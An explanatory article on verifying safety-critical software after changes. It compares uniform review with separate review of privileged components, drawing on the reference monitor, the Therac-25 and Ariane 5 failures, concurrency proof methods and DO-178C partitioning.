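# Reviewing every software component alike, or the privileged ones separately, in safety-critical systems

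## What is the choice between reviewing everything alike and reviewing privileged parts separately?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or cause similarly serious harm. Engineers change most such systems after they are first verified, by fixing faults, adding features or replacing libraries. After each change, the owners must decide how much of the earlier verification still counts, and they can follow one of two policies. Under uniform review, every component gets the same verification after any change. Under separate review, engineers isolate the components that could cause harm, verify those strictly, and verify the rest less strictly. The choice took its modern form in American military computing around 1970, and makers of medical devices face it with each software release.

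### A pump and a change to its display

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose its software has four parts. Dose control drives the motor to maintain the set rate. The display shows the rate and accepts the numbers the nurse types. A logging program records settings and alarms, and an update program downloads new software over the hospital network and installs it. Commercial pumps are similar. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), their software governs key aspects of the user interface, controls the pumping mechanism and performs key safety functions.

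A programmer now rewrites the display code that formats numbers so that the rate appears in larger digits, but doesn't change dose control. Does anyone need to verify dose control, the log, or the updater again?

Recent recalls suggest that a look at the screen is not enough review for display software, even if the display only shows information. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026), a notice from the blood-transfusion association, says that entering a rate with two leading zeros could freeze the pump's interface in an alarm state if the rate also exceeded the limits in the drug library, the hospital's table of permitted settings. Therapy could then stop or start late. Reports linked two serious injuries to the pump's software faults, this one and another in the battery gauge. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026)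 describes a pump that may fail to warn a clinician who starts an infusion outside a soft limit, one that staff can override after a warning. The patient may then get too much or too little. FDA lists the cause as a software design change. The same manufacturer, ICU Medical, also had to correct its Plum Duo pump, in which FDA says two sequences of programming steps and alarms could leave the interface unresponsive. Recall notices cover only products with problems, and most changes to a display surely hurt no one.

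A component is any part of a system that can be changed separately. The pump's components include its four programs, its configuration and its drug library, which is a data file. In a system built around an AI model, prompts and model weights are also components. A change is any alteration to a component after its verification. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines verification as producing objective evidence that the output of a development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Testing, static analysis, code inspection and walkthroughs can all produce such evidence. Validation is FDA's term for the broader conclusion that the software meets its users' needs and can continue to do so. FDA defines a formal design review as a documented, systematic examination of a design, with participants from outside the development team. In the names of the two policies,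 "review" has a broader meaning and includes every kind of verification.

### What makes a component privileged

A component is privileged, regardless of its size or purpose, if its failure or misuse could by itself break a safety or security requirement. The pump's updater might be a few hundred lines long and idle for most of the year, but it can replace the dose control code, so a fault in the updater can cause any harm that a fault in dose control can. A reporting application that reads exported logs and draws charts on another machine might have a hundred thousand lines and no way to alter a patient's dose.

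*Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes secure military computers of the 1970s that barred any program with access to secret material from writing to less secret places. The print spooler, a utility that passes documents to printers, could not follow this rule because it had to read top-secret documents and also write unclassified ones to their own queues. Designers therefore exempted it, and then had to show that it would never mix the two, even under attack. Backup programs and network interfaces were in the same position. The exemption made the spooler privileged, although a description of its job would not suggest that it was critical.

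In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson (1990) gives the idea a general form. He calls a component trusted if it has to work for the system to meet its specification, and he calls the set of all such components the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that the system relies on the component, whether or not the component deserves it. Anything a trusted component depends on to work is also trusted, so the base extends to the operating system, the processor, the power supply and the staff who grant access.

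The trusted computing base depends on the stated requirement, so an engineer has to decide whether a component is privileged separately for each requirement. One requirement might be that the pump must never exceed a maximum rate fixed inside dose control. If dose control checks that maximum itself, and the display can only send it a number, the display is outside the trusted computing base. The display is inside for the requirement that the patient receives the rate the nurse meant to set, because the nurse sets the rate through it. Logging is outside for both requirements, but inside for a third, that the hospital can later reconstruct what the patient received.

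Lampson's method keeps the set of privileged components small by moving only the functions that the requirement needs into a small core. In his example, a purchasing department prepares orders with a large, complicated word processor. If a simple privileged program displays the finished order for the user to confirm, the word processor need not be trusted and can be treated as ordinary.

### The reference monitor

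In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson how to stop a malicious user who could write and run programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) found that the makers of existing operating systems had added security controls ad hoc, so nobody could establish which parts of a system needed controls or whether all of those parts had them. "Tiger teams" of authorised attackers had so far succeeded against every system they tried. Anderson thought that even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown.

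The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted actions (read, write, execute) in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism:

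- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two requirements.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

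Anderson applies the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with this confinement suspended, which broke the second requirement. If GCOS III itself is treated as the checking mechanism, it broke the third requirement, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Attackers had also penetrated the system several times already, which counted against the first requirement.

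Separate review follows from the third requirement. A large operating system might, with luck, resist tampering and check every access, but it cannot be small enough to verify completely. Complete verification therefore requires removing every function that the check does not need. The removed functions must then be held to a separate, weaker standard, because they are the bulk that made complete verification impossible. The idea predates Anderson. MacKenzie and Pottinger trace it to a 1967 talk by Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency, who wanted to limit code with unrestricted access to memory to "a few well-tested units" and put the extra cost of a properly designed supervisor program at probably no more than 10 per cent. A demonstration version of the reduced mechanism, which the MITRE Corporation later wrote for the Air Force, had about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions,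 at least two hundred times fewer than GCOS III, though it also did far less.

Nibaldi (1979), in the MITRE report *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, argues that if the trusted computing base contains all the security mechanisms, a proof that it is valid implies that the rest of the system will behave correctly with respect to the policy. The proof covers only that policy, so proving that a pump keeps patient records confidential doesn't show that it delivers the right doses. Nibaldi also advises designers to keep other functions out of the trusted software so that reviewers can concentrate on what matters, and warns that untrusted code running in the hardware's privileged region could subvert all the controls.

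### The case for uniform review

Separate review requires someone to decide first which components are privileged. People make that decision early, often from a design document, and even a sensible person would have wrongly classed a component like the print spooler as unprivileged. Such mistakes tend to stay hidden because the misjudged component gets the weaker checks, which are less likely to expose them. Uniform review avoids this risk because it doesn't require anyone to decide which components are privileged.

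FDA's experience with medical devices gives this some support. FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software, and 192 of those (79 per cent) involved defects introduced by changes made after the product was first on the market. Because software is complex, a change that looks small and local may significantly affect the whole system. FDA therefore set a firm rule that the manufacturer must re-establish that the software is validated after any change, even a small one. The rule still stands, because FDA's newer guidance on software assurance replaces only the section of the 2002 document on production equipment and quality-system software.

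The recall figures are old, and they give no rate of failure per change because they count recalls but not changes. They also do not separate changes to privileged components from changes to ordinary ones, which is the comparison needed for this dispute. FDA's rule does not require uniform review. After a change, the manufacturer must analyse the effect on the entire system, then do "an appropriate level" of regression testing (retesting unchanged code) on the parts that the change could have affected, so testing may differ between components.

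### The case for separate review

Verification effort is limited, and no amount of it can establish with certainty that a large program is correct. The FDA acknowledges that a developer "cannot test forever" and that most software is too complex to test exhaustively. Reviewing every component alike therefore leaves the privileged ones as incompletely checked as the rest.

In an invented example, the pump's software has 40,000 lines, 2,000 of them privileged, and the team has 200 hours for review after a change. Spread evenly, that is one hour for every 200 lines. If the team instead spends half its time on the privileged code, which includes dose control, that code gets an hour for every 20 lines, ten times as much. The rest, including the display, gets an hour for every 380 lines, which cuts its review time by a little under half. At an hour for every 20 lines, reviewers may approach the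 completeness that Anderson asked for, which uniform review could not reach anywhere on this budget.

The FDA partly supports the principle. It wants validation effort to match the software's complexity and the risk of its use, with only baseline activities for lower-risk devices, but this mainly distinguishes one device from another. Some safety standards go further and grade the components within a single device, giving each a criticality level based on the worst harm its failure could cause.

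Supporters of uniform review worry that privileged code will be misclassified as ordinary. By the same arithmetic, if 500 of the supposedly ordinary lines turn out to be privileged, they have had about half the scrutiny that uniform review would have given them. Whether separate review is worth this risk depends on how often the classification is wrong and how much harm the misclassified lines can do.

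### Whether the separation is real

Lampson's clearest case for separate review is an elevator. Its control system may be very complex, with several cars to schedule and calls from many floors. Its brake only has to stop the car if it exceeds a fixed speed. Lampson argues that nobody needs to trust the scheduler to prevent overspeed, because the brake does not depend on anything else. If the brake needs power to close and shares the scheduler's power supply, it is no longer independent, and the argument no longer justifies a light review of the scheduler.

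Some pump designers build a separation of this kind. *Designing a Wearable Drug Delivery Pump*, a trade-press article in ONdrugDelivery, describes one processor that runs both the pumping and the user interface, and a second, independent safety processor that monitors critical parameters such as motor activity and can disable the mechanism. This design separates the safety processor from everything else, but the display and dose control still share a processor, so the design alone gives no reason to assume that a change to the display won't affect dose control. A safety processor that can only stop the motor also can't protect a patient when the danger is a stopped infusion.

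Components on separate hardware can still share a resource. In February 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of a phone app that lets people view data from their insulin pump and, to a limited extent, control it. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the app could repeatedly crash and be restarted by the phone's operating system. This increased Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump could shut down and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April FDA had 224 reports of injury and none of death, and it put the recall in its most serious class. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) attributes the problem to a software design change and records that some users still had it after the first corrected version. A reviewer might well have marked the app as privileged because it could control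 the pump, but the harm came through the battery, which would not have appeared in a list of the app's control functions.

A real separation can also be lost as the software changes. Suppose the display starts checking each typed rate against the drug library so that the nurse gets a warning sooner. Because this looks like an improvement to an ordinary component, it gets only a light review. Some months later, another programmer notices that dose control makes the same check and deletes it there as a duplicate. Only the display's check can now stop a typing error from causing an overdose, though the display's code has not changed since its last light review.

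Engineers have built separation kernels to enforce this boundary. These are small operating-system cores that only keep components apart and control the channels between them. However the boundary is enforced, the choice between the two policies depends on whether the display can affect dose control only through their declared interface, and whether that stays true after every later change to either of them. If so, strict review of the display takes up hours that could have gone to reviewing dose control. If not, or if it stops being true without anyone noticing, a fault that a light review misses in the display could also affect dose control.

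## How can a change in one component break another that nobody touched?

A change to the display alone can stop the pump's motor, because the display and dose control use the same memory and take turns on the same processor. Memory and processor time are shared state, which is anything that two components can both affect. The designers declared one interface between these two programs, a message that carries a new rate. Any other effect of the display on dose control is interference.

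Older airliners avoided most interference by giving each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, its own computer. Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that a fault in one function was unlikely to spread because the functions shared so little. But separate computers take up space, add weight and use power, and a large airliner could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions. Designers therefore proposed putting several functions on one computer, which removes the natural barrier between them.

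### The channels of interference

One component can break another most directly through shared memory. If the display writes one digit past the end of its text buffer, it may overwrite the rate stored by dose control. The stack, a program's temporary working area, can also outgrow its reserved space and overwrite other data. In an AI agent, the model's context window (the text it works from) is also shared state because several tools can add to it.

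A change to one component can delay another that shares its processor, even when neither is faulty. For example, if a display is changed to show larger digits, it takes longer to draw them, and if the display has priority over dose control, the next motor pulse comes late. *Partitioning OS based on RTAI LXRT Linux* considers two functions that share a control unit under a priority-based operating system. Running one can delay the other, so engineers have to analyse both before they can argue that either is on time. A faulty function can cause worse delays by monopolising the processor.

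One component can also break another through a device or file that they share. NC State's *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, lists ways bad code can disrupt a small controller that regulates the current through a bright LED. The touchscreen code and the current regulator share an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number, so code that reconfigures the converter can spoil the regulator's measurements. Code that slows the processor's clock lets the peak current rise, and code that fills a shared queue leaves no room for other messages. In the pump, the updater might replace the drug library while dose control is reading it, so that dose control combines a drug's entry from the old file with a limit from the new one.

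A failure can also spread through error handling. Many small controllers have a watchdog, a timer that resets the processor if the software stops responding. Suppose a new version of the logging program hangs when its storage is full. The watchdog restarts the whole processor, and the infusion stops until the pump is ready again, even though dose control was working normally.

One component can break another through shared credentials, the passwords, keys and accounts that let a program act. Suppose the log and the updater sign in to the hospital network with the same account, and a new version of the log contains a mistyped password. After several failed attempts the server locks the account, and the updater can no longer fetch a correction to dose control. Sharing an account can also give a component too much access. If an administrator lets the account replace program files because the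 updater needs to, the log can replace them too.

Components that run on separate computers can still interfere with each other through the system they both control. The autothrottle sets an aircraft's engine thrust and the autopilot sets its pitch angle, and a change in either affects the other. Rushby quotes an engineer's complaint that the autothrottle "constantly upsets" the autopilot's control of the flight path. Tandem's phone app similarly affected its insulin pump by draining the pump's battery.

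### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. The details come mainly from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on lawsuits and regulators' files.

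In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen within 8 seconds. The screen showed "beam ready". The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Based on later simulations, he received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after the accident, the same keystrokes caused a fatal overdose in another patient in Tyler.

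The machine ran several programs at once, which communicated through shared variables. The keyboard program stored the chosen mode and energy in a two-byte variable. Another program read one byte and moved the turntable, which puts the equipment for electrons or X-rays in the beam's path. A data-entry program used the other byte to look up the machine's operating parameters, then set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds. According to Leveson and Turner, the data-entry program detected corrections only during the first of several delays in that period. A later correction from X-rays to electrons therefore moved the turntable but left the operating parameters set for X-rays, which need a much stronger beam. The software apparently did not check that the two agreed.

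Programmers call such a fault a race, because the outcome depends on which of two concurrent programs acts first, and this one spread through shared memory. Someone who read only the keyboard program would have found nothing wrong, because it stored the correction properly. The machine's scheduler classed the keyboard program as noncritical, but that label only determined when the program ran.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier machines, including routines from the Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same bug in his Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that students' unusual editing had been blowing that machine's fuses for years but had harmed nobody, because independent hardware circuits kept the beam off. AECL left out some of the hardware protection in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.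 With less hardware protection, the bug could kill patients even if nobody had changed the code that contained it.

AECL had missed several chances to find the race. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy". Its quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use is a poor way to expose a race. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, reproduced the fault only by practising until he could edit a prescription fast enough. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he told them that the edits had to be fast. A test that varied the operator's timing would have exposed the race, but the testers would have needed a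 reason to suspect timing.

AECL's repair included another shared variable, which indicated that the cursor had left the command line. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reproduces a letter in which the FDA attributed the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington, to a second software defect. The software skipped a check on the turntable's position whenever a shared one-byte counter was zero, which happened on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner argue that focusing on particular bugs is not the way to make a system safe. To find both defects, a reviewer would have had to examine every shared variable, checking what the code reading it assumed and which programs could break that assumption.

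### Checking every step against every assertion

In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, Owicki and Gries (1976) had already turned that question into a mechanical procedure. They first prove each process (a program that runs alongside others) correct as if it ran alone. For each step, the proof includes an assertion, which is a statement about the variables that must be true when the process reaches that step. `{P} S {Q}` means that if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, Q is true afterwards.

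A reviewer then lists the assertions of one process and the steps of another that can change a variable. For every assertion A and every step T, the reviewer has to show that

`{A and pre(T)} T {A}`

where `pre(T)` is the assertion attached to T. In other words, if A is true when the other process is about to take step T, it must still be true after T. The assertion x ≥ y survives a step that adds 1 to x, but x = y does not. If all the pairs pass for all the processes, each proof remains valid when the processes run together, whatever the order of their steps.

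For the Therac-25, one assertion would have been that the operating parameters match the mode and energy in the shared variable. The keyboard program makes this false when it stores a new mode, so a written check of the pair fails no matter how fast the operator types. The reviewer would then have had to prove that the data-entry program always noticed the change before treatment, and would have failed.

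If the processes are the same size, the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of processes. Suppose there are three processes, each with 10 steps and 10 assertions. The reviewer checks each of the 30 steps against the 20 assertions of the other two processes, which makes 30 × 20 = 600 checks. A fourth process raises this to 40 × 30 = 1,200. For n such processes, the number is 100n(n − 1).

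If a programmer changes one step in the three-process system but leaves all the assertions the same, the reviewer repeats 20 checks and the proof of the process that contains the step. If the assertion attached to the step changes too, the reviewer must also check the 20 steps of the other processes against the new assertion, for a total of 40 checks.

Most of the checks are trivial, because most steps change no variable in the assertion. In Owicki and Gries's example, two processes search an array for its first positive number, one looking at the even positions and the other at the odd. Only one assignment in the odd search changes a variable in the even search's assertions, and it affects only one clause. But the reviewer needs both processes' assertions to know this.

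In a later comment on his paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Leslie Lamport describes the Owicki-Gries method as a way to structure the proof of a global invariant, a statement about the whole system that every step must preserve. He adds that the method does not let one break the proof cleanly into a hierarchy of parts. The pump's display team could not finish its part of such a proof without reading dose control's assertions, and would have to recheck its part whenever those assertions changed.

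### Stating what each process relies on

The computer scientist Cliff Jones addressed this problem in the early 1980s with the rely-guarantee method. Each process has a rely condition, which describes the changes other processes may make to the shared state, and a guarantee condition, which describes the changes it may make itself. Together, the two conditions form a contract. Certification schemes also use contracts to determine how much earlier evidence still counts.

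The reviewer must check that every step of a process satisfies that process's guarantee, and that the process's assertions remain true after any change its rely condition permits. Each process's guarantee must also imply the rely conditions of all the others. In the system of three processes, this takes 30 checks on steps, 30 on assertions and 6 between conditions, or 66 instead of 600. With four processes, it takes 40 + 40 + 12 = 92 instead of 1,200. After a change to one step, the reviewer repeats the proof of that process and checks the new step against the process's guarantee. If the step passes, the proofs of the other processes remain valid.

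Owicki and Gries verify a program in which one process puts items into a buffer and another takes them out, and the pump could use the same design for its records. Dose control adds records to a buffer that holds 10, and the log removes them. The variable `in` counts the records added and `out` counts those removed, so `in − out` is the number waiting. Dose control adds a record only if `in − out` is less than 10. It relies on the log never changing `in` or lowering `out`. The log's programmers can change anything else in the log without invalidating dose control's proof.

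Now suppose they add a feature that moves `out` back after a failed upload so that the log can resend records. With `in` at 100 and `out` at 95, dose control calculates that five records are waiting and finds that there is room for another. Before it writes, the log moves `out` back to 90, so all ten places are in use again. Dose control, whose code nobody has changed, then overwrites a record that the log was about to resend and that the hospital may need. A reviewer who checked the new feature against the rely condition would have rejected the feature without reading dose control's code.

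A rely condition only protects against the effects it describes. If the log crashes, it still meets the condition that it never lowers `out`, but the buffer fills up and dose control waits forever for a free place. The notation `{P} S {Q}` does not cover this, because it does not require S to finish. Owicki and Gries prove termination and the absence of deadlock (processes all waiting for one another) separately. They assume nothing about how fast each process runs, so an engineer who needs the motor pulse to arrive within a certain number of milliseconds has to make another argument.

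### Leaving out what a component cannot touch

Another approach is to show that two components do not share the memory in question at all. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic for this purpose around 2000. In separation logic, `P * R` means that memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and R of the other. The frame rule is then:

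If `{P} C {Q}` holds, then `{P * R} C {Q * R}` also holds, provided that C does not assign to any variable that appears in R.

A proof about a command C and the memory it uses therefore still holds when the system contains any amount of other memory, and whatever was true of that other memory stays true. The rule works because proving `{P} C {Q}` here, unlike in the work of Owicki and Gries, also requires showing that C touches no existing memory except what P describes.

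Take two variables, `screen` and `rate`, each of which contains the address of a memory cell. The display keeps the number it shows in one cell, and dose control keeps the pump's rate in the other. Write `screen ↦ 5` for "the cell at address `screen` contains 5", and `[screen] := 6` for the command that puts 6 into that cell. The display's programmer proves

`{screen ↦ 5} [screen] := 6 {screen ↦ 6}`

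without mentioning dose control. If dose control's cell contains 9, the frame rule gives

`{screen ↦ 5 * rate ↦ 9} [screen] := 6 {screen ↦ 6 * rate ↦ 9}`

and the pump's rate is still 9. With an ordinary "and" in place of the star, the inference could fail. If both addresses pointed to one cell containing 5, the display's command would also change the rate to 6.

The side condition excludes commands such as `rate := screen`, which copies the display's address into dose control's variable. This command doesn't change the display's cell, so `{screen ↦ 5} rate := screen {screen ↦ 5}` is true. But `rate` now points to the display's cell, so adding `rate ↦ 9` to both sides would give a false conclusion.

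If the three processes in the earlier count used separate memory, the reviewer could skip all 600 cross-checks. Real components usually have to share something, though. The basic frame rule also covers only memory, so a display that uses separate memory may still delay the motor.

### When a change forces a full re-check

All three methods let a reviewer avoid repeating most of the work after a change, if somebody has written down what each component relies on. Without that record, the reviewer cannot rule out any component beforehand and has to work out from the code what each one assumes. This is the main case in which shared state forces a full re-check. Many systems lack such a record, and uniform review is a reasonable way to handle them. Leveson and Turner found that AECL had apparently produced very little software documentation for the Therac-25.

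Even with good records, a change in one component can break another. The change may violate a stated condition, in which case the reviewer has to check every component that relies on that condition. It may also affect other components through something the conditions don't mention, such as a shared battery. And a faulty component can violate a condition its developers claimed it met, unless something outside the component prevents this, a protection engineers call partitioning.

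### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. Its two guidance units, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement, were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, particularly in their software. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traces the accident to an alignment function inside these units. The function works out which way is down and which way is north before launch, and its results are meaningless after lift-off.

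On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Launch teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

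Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition, the alignment function tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion raised an error. The specification required a guidance unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit had already shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran identical software on the same data. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, because one cause disabled two supposedly independent units. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

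The failure spread through error handling. Nobody needed the result of the conversion, and the guidance units were otherwise working properly. The designers had assumed that any error would come from a random hardware fault, in which case switching to the backup makes sense. To keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, the engineers had protected only four of the seven variables they knew could cause a conversion error. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, but they were wrong about the horizontal variable.

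The board found that a ground test using simulated acceleration signals from Ariane 5's predicted flight would have exposed the fault. Simulations of complete flights could have exposed it too, but in 1992 the project decided to run them with software models instead of the real guidance units. Repeating the old tests would not have helped. The supplier tested the units rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the units' specification. Uniform review would therefore have caught the fault only if the reviewers had also updated the test conditions. A rule to review only the changed components could have skipped the guidance software, because the change was to the rocket.

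The partners had discussed leaving three variables unprotected and had agreed to it at several contractual levels. But the source code did not give the reasons, and there was so much documentation that the assumption was, in Lions's words, "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". A record of what a component relies on therefore helps little unless the people who change its surroundings can find it. The board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check those assumptions against the restrictions on each piece of equipment.

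## When do safety standards let a component be verified less strictly?

Most safety standards allow lighter verification of a component if its failure would do little harm and its developers show that it can't disturb a component whose failure would do more. The standards differ in how they grade harm and how much proof of separation they require. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, has the clearest grades.

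### Levels A to E in aviation

RTCA, a US non-profit body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and it is still the current edition in late 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require developers to use it, but the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as one acceptable way to comply with airworthiness regulations. A developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives it the same status in Europe.

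Safety engineers work out the worst effect a component's misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the component's criticality level, which DO-178C calls the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 21 |
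| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, or a little more work for the crew | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer must achieve, such as making the source code comply with the detailed requirements. Independence means that someone other than the item's developer does the checking. The counts come from *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools. Of the 71 objectives, 43 concern verification, and the rest cover matters such as planning and version control.

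Published counts of the objectives that need independence vary a little, but a second source supports the difference of 13 between level C, with 8, and level B, with 21. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA that rewrites DO-178C as an explicit argument, lists 13 objectives that need independence at level B but not at level C.

According to their analysis, a developer has less to verify at a lower level. At level D, the developer tests the finished program against its high-level requirements, including its response to abnormal inputs, but need not verify detailed requirements or source code. At level C, the developer must verify both, and the tests must execute every statement in the code. At level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false.

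Level A adds only two objectives. One covers machine code that the compiler generates without matching source code. The other is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure of testing that requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Suppose a pump may start its motor only if its door is closed and the rate is at most 100, but the programmer has typed the limit as 1,000. One test closes the door and sets a rate of 50, and the motor starts. Another opens the door at the same rate, and the motor stays off. The decision has been both true and false, which is enough for level B, but neither test has revealed the mistake. MC/DC requires a third test with the door closed and the rate too high. If the tester uses the requirement to choose a rate, such as 200, the motor starts when it shouldn't, which reveals the mistake.

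Moving a component from level A to level B removes only two objectives, though 12 fewer need independence. Moving it from C to D removes 36. Separating components therefore saves much work only if some of them belong at level D or E.

Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies on a separate safety assessment of the whole system to determine a component's level. Even at level D, software developers must tell the safety assessors about derived requirements, which are requirements the developers add themselves. In the earlier pump example, the display began checking rates against the drug library and later became the only protection against typing errors. Under DO-178C, the new check would probably have been a derived requirement, and the assessors could have asked whether the display still belonged at its old level. They could have asked again when a programmer proposed to delete dose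 control's check.

### Three components on one processor

If developers cannot demonstrate partitioning and independence between components of different levels, DO-178C requires them to assign all the components the level for the most severe failure that any of them could contribute to. To keep separate levels, they must show, among other things, that no component can alter another's code or data, or use processor time outside its own schedule. Holloway and Graydon find that even the level D objectives include this check of the partitioning.

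DO-178B left some doubt about whether a partition could tolerate breaches. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, explains that new wording in DO-178C removed that doubt. DO-178C also extended partitioning to components on different hardware, including multicore processors.

Suppose a cockpit computer runs an attitude display at level A, a route planner at level C and a maintenance log at level D. The attitude display shows the pilots whether the aircraft is climbing or banking. The sizes below are invented. Each cell gives the level, the number of objectives and, in brackets, how many of them need independence.

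| Component | Lines of code | Without partitioning | With partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude display | 10,000 | A: 71 (33) | A: 71 (33) |
| Route planner | 20,000 | A: 71 (33) | C: 62 (8) |
| Maintenance log | 30,000 | A: 71 (33) | D: 26 (5) |
| Partitioning software | 2,000 | Not needed | A: 71 (33) |

The partitioning software is at level A because it must have at least the highest level of the components it separates. The amount of code at each level is a better guide to the verification work than the number of objectives, because an objective takes far less work for 2,000 lines than for 30,000, and a team can meet some objectives, such as those for planning, once for several components. Partitioning raises the total number of objectives from 213 to 230, but it cuts the code that needs MC/DC from 60,000 lines to 12,000, and the log's 30,000 lines no longer need any measurement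 of code coverage.

The same difference applies when a programmer rewrites the log. Without partitioning, the new code needs level A evidence, even though nobody would be hurt if the log itself failed. Partitioning lowers the requirement to level D, as long as the partitions still isolate the log.

Partitioning does not make the information one component sends to another more reliable. A faulty route planner can still send the attitude display a wrong steering cue. DO-178C therefore has reviewers confirm that a higher-level component can protect itself against erroneous inputs from a lower-level one, and the FAA tells its engineers to evaluate whether that protection is adequate. The display should at least reject impossible values. If it can't detect a plausible but wrong cue, and that cue could cause a crash, level C is too low for the planner.

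### A helicopter project that faced the choice

*Software partitioning for safety-critical airborne systems in practice* (Keuning, 2000) describes a project at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to develop a device that managed a helicopter's flight displays. Corrupting some of the device's data could be catastrophic, so the components that handled those data were at level A. Other components were at levels B and E.

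The team considered developing everything to level A because the lower-level components were fairly small. Keuning thinks this might have taken less effort at first, but each later addition, such as a new maintenance or debugging function, could have needed level A verification. The team chose partitioning mainly because of these future changes.

The project nearly had to give up partitioning because one way of protecting memory added up to 50 per cent to execution time. Another added less than 5 per cent, and the finished system lost only about 1 per cent of its performance. Developing the partitioning took about 1 per cent of the project's total effort. The software used about 20 KB more of each kind of memory, out of roughly 500 KB.

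The team also restricted how components could affect one another. A component could read data from any level but write only to data at its own level. Where a component read lower-level data, the team verified that invalid values could not cause an uncontrolled failure. Only level A software could start software at another level, partly because the level E software must never run in flight.

The device passed certification under DO-178B, which is good evidence that partitioning was practical and cheap on a simple 1990s processor. The evidence for the saving is weaker, because Keuning reports that reduced verification easily covered the cost of partitioning, especially after modifications, but gives no figure, and the laboratory was assessing its own design.

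### Whether the other standards follow the same rule

Three international standards have a similar rule for mixed systems. IEC 61508-3, for software in industrial control and protection systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and a separate category, QM, for components that need only ordinary quality management. IEC 62304, for medical device software, has classes A to C. Level A is the strictest in aviation, but A is the least strict for cars and medical devices.

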